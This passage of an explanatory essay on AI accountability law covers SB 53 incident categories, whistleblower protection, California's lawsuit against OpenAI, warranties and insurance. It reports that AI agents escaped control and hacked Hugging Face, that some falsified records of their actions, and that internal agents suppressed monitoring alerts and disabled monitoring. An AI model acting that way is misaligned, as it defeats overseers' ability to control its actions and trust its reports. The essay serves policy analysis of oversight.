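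The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

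SB 53 relies more on publication. The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that it wanted to create more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The law places its fullest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. About every three months, these companies must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

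SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban includes statements about whether they follow their own framework, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. For example, if a large developer's framework requires the safety team to approve every model before release, the company breaks the law by falsely claiming that the team approved a model. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

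This would do little for the bank. Calder may be too small for most of SB 53 to apply, and its claim about harmful requests in general isn't necessarily a claim about catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't require an outside audit, so the chance of detection depends largely on whether the Attorney General has a reason to investigate.

New York's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), the law also explicitly forbids materially false or misleading submissions to the regulator.

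Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, a regular check that SB 53 lacks. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Under the original version of SB 813, certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries their systems caused. That would have rewarded developers for getting certified, but also given them another reason to look for a lenient certifier.

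Audit requirements for frontier developers were still only proposals in Congress in late November 2026, according to Goyal and colleagues. In September, California's Attorney General and a bipartisan group of attorneys general from other states had urged Congress to act immediately (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The White House accord of September 2026 carries no penalty. It may still affect what companies do, since OpenAI said that its November agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. Even though the accord has no penalty, a state could use ordinary consumer law to sue a company for deception if it falsely tells customers that it has an independent auditor.

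### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported

Goyal and colleagues write that the July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53's duty to report, because the law covers only "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
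3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

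The fourth kind comes closest, because some of the agents falsified records of their actions. But it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the deception pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

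A later episode fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI also filed a report with the state, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law. The exemption protects legitimate secrets but makes it hard to tell whether companies are complying.

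New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. The European code has a wider definition and gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but it's unclear how far that duty covers unreleased models. Some of the agents at Hugging Face ran on such models.

OpenAI has since promised to go further than SB 53 requires. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Nobody can fine OpenAI merely for changing that framework.

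### What informants add

If Calder ran its test eight times and reported only the best run, an outsider might never find out, but perhaps 20 employees would know. If each has a 2% chance of telling a regulator, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Together with a 10% chance that someone outside discovers the lie, this gives Calder a 40% chance of exposure. The $1 million fine now deters lies worth up to $400,000 instead of $100,000. If legal protection raised each employee's chance of reporting the lie to 5%, the chance of exposure would be 68%. In practice employees don't decide independently, because one dismissal can frighten all 20 into silence and one resignation can encourage several to speak.

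SB 53 protects employees who disclose information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that this protection applies only if employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Employee reports to the state are also exempt from the public records law, so a journalist can't use it to obtain a report and identify its author.

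The protection has two important gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who noticed seven unexplained computing bills would have to rely on California's general law for people who report illegal conduct. It also doesn't cover the laboratory's staff, who don't work for Calder. They would need a clause in the laboratory's contract that lets them report suspected crimes or serious dangers to the authorities.

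In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act has applied since August 2026. The US has no equivalent federal law specific to AI, although senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. People who report that a company has deceived its investors can already earn a reward from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. On a $300 million penalty, that would be $30 million to $90 million, which could make up for a lost career. Rewards this large might also attract weak accusations, though informants earn nothing unless the case succeeds.

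Connecticut's S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. This makes it harder for them to say that they didn't know about the reported risks. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could later use the summaries to argue that the company knew its public statements were false.

Legal protection doesn't help much if employees doubt it will work. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, whatever the reason, may have made their colleagues more cautious. California accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and the state's Attorney General has publicly asked anyone with information to contact his office.

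### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, making two claims based on laws much older than SB 53. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

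The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety. According to the state, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the company in fact broke its own internal policies, left out safeguards during experiments, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

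OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than it had disclosed publicly. But the state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it responded to subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its agents' behaviour, including publishing technical and independent reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI also denies stonewalling, and says it has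 briefed the Attorney General's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face.

No court has yet ruled on any of this. Even if every laboratory has a problem, OpenAI could still have described its own safeguards inaccurately. But the state still has to prove that specific assurances were misleading when OpenAI made them, and an escape doesn't prove that nobody was monitoring.

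The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count many more violations when they penalize misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

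The case could be valuable even if the penalties are small. Daniel Ho, a Stanford researcher who worked with Goyal, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A court can compel OpenAI to produce records that no outside evaluator could demand. Myrow adds that this depends on the two sides not settling before trial.

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law, as Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups. Florida, which had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, asked a court to stop the company from continuing its frontier work without third-party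 oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, third-party oversight of that work would become compulsory for OpenAI without any new law.

### Contracts, warranties and insurance

The bank can protect itself without waiting for a prosecutor by asking Calder for a warranty, a promise in the contract that a stated fact is true. If the fact turns out to be false, Calder owes compensation whether it lied or made an honest mistake, so the bank doesn't have to prove what anyone at Calder knew.

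The warranty needs a precise test. Suppose the bank has the model's responses to 3,000 harmful user requests graded, and the contract gives it a refund if eight or more gave dangerous help. A model that fails on 1 in 200 requests would trigger the refund about 98% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Because detection is so likely, a full refund removes nearly all of Calder's gain from lying, and even a small payment on top of it would make the lie unprofitable.

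Claims about Calder's conduct are harder to check, so the penalty for false ones has to be larger. The bank could have Calder warrant that it disclosed every test of the version it sold, and require Calder to keep its testing logs and show them to an auditor after a serious incident. But American courts may refuse to enforce a payment far larger than any reasonable estimate of the bank's loss, so the bank can't simply set the penalty at $100 million. Calder's lawyers will probably also ask to cap its total liability, and a low cap could make the warranty almost worthless.

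A contract with the bank also does little to protect strangers whom Calder's model might harm. A government buying AI systems is better placed to include strangers' safety in its terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits for such purchases, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

Insurers have their own reason to check Calder's claims, because they pay when things go wrong. If an insurer sees a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million payout, it has to charge at least $500,000 a year. If an audit convinced the insurer that the chance was 0.5%, Calder could save $250,000 a year, which would cover much of the cost of the most basic audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. Calder would also have reason to answer the insurer's questions truthfully, because an insurer can often cancel a policy obtained with false answers.

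Insurance works less well for the worst outcomes. An insurer whose payout is capped at $50 million loses the same amount whether an accident causes $50 million of damage or $10 billion. Insurers also have little reason to check risks that their policies exclude. Insurers have asked governments for decisions on exclusions for AI risks, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to decide quickly and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

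### Whether the duties produce only paperwork

A sceptic could say these laws will mostly produce documents. SB 53 lets developers meet some of its duties with system cards they already publish, so a company could comply without changing its practices. Companies also write their own frameworks, so they have reason to promise only what they are sure to deliver. Even audits can become what Brundage and colleagues call a "checkbox exercise", in which the auditor confirms that a procedure exists without checking whether it works.

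Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, give a good reason to take mandatory reports seriously. In October 2023, a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. But it also had to tell regulators what had happened, and investors who sued could compare the two accounts. In March 2025, a federal court ruled that the differences were enough for key claims to proceed, including the claim that the company knew its statements were false or was reckless about them. The court didn't decide whether the claims were true, but the investors would have had a much weaker case without the mandatory reports.

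Required documents can raise the chance of detecting false claims even if nobody reads them when they arrive, but only if they contain facts that someone can later compare with other evidence. A list of every test a developer ran would qualify, unlike a page about its commitment to safety.

The Cruise case also shows how the law can discourage precise claims. The court let investors challenge the statement that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an engineering standard defines that term. It rejected their challenge to "fully driverless", which it took to mean only that the cars had no safety driver. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public, and note that courts often treat general statements about safety as sales talk.

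A lawyer following that advice would tell Calder to replace "fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests result in dangerous help" with "we take safety seriously", which would leave the public nothing to check. Customers and regulators can prevent this by requiring Calder to state the number. The bank, for example, can refuse to sign without it.
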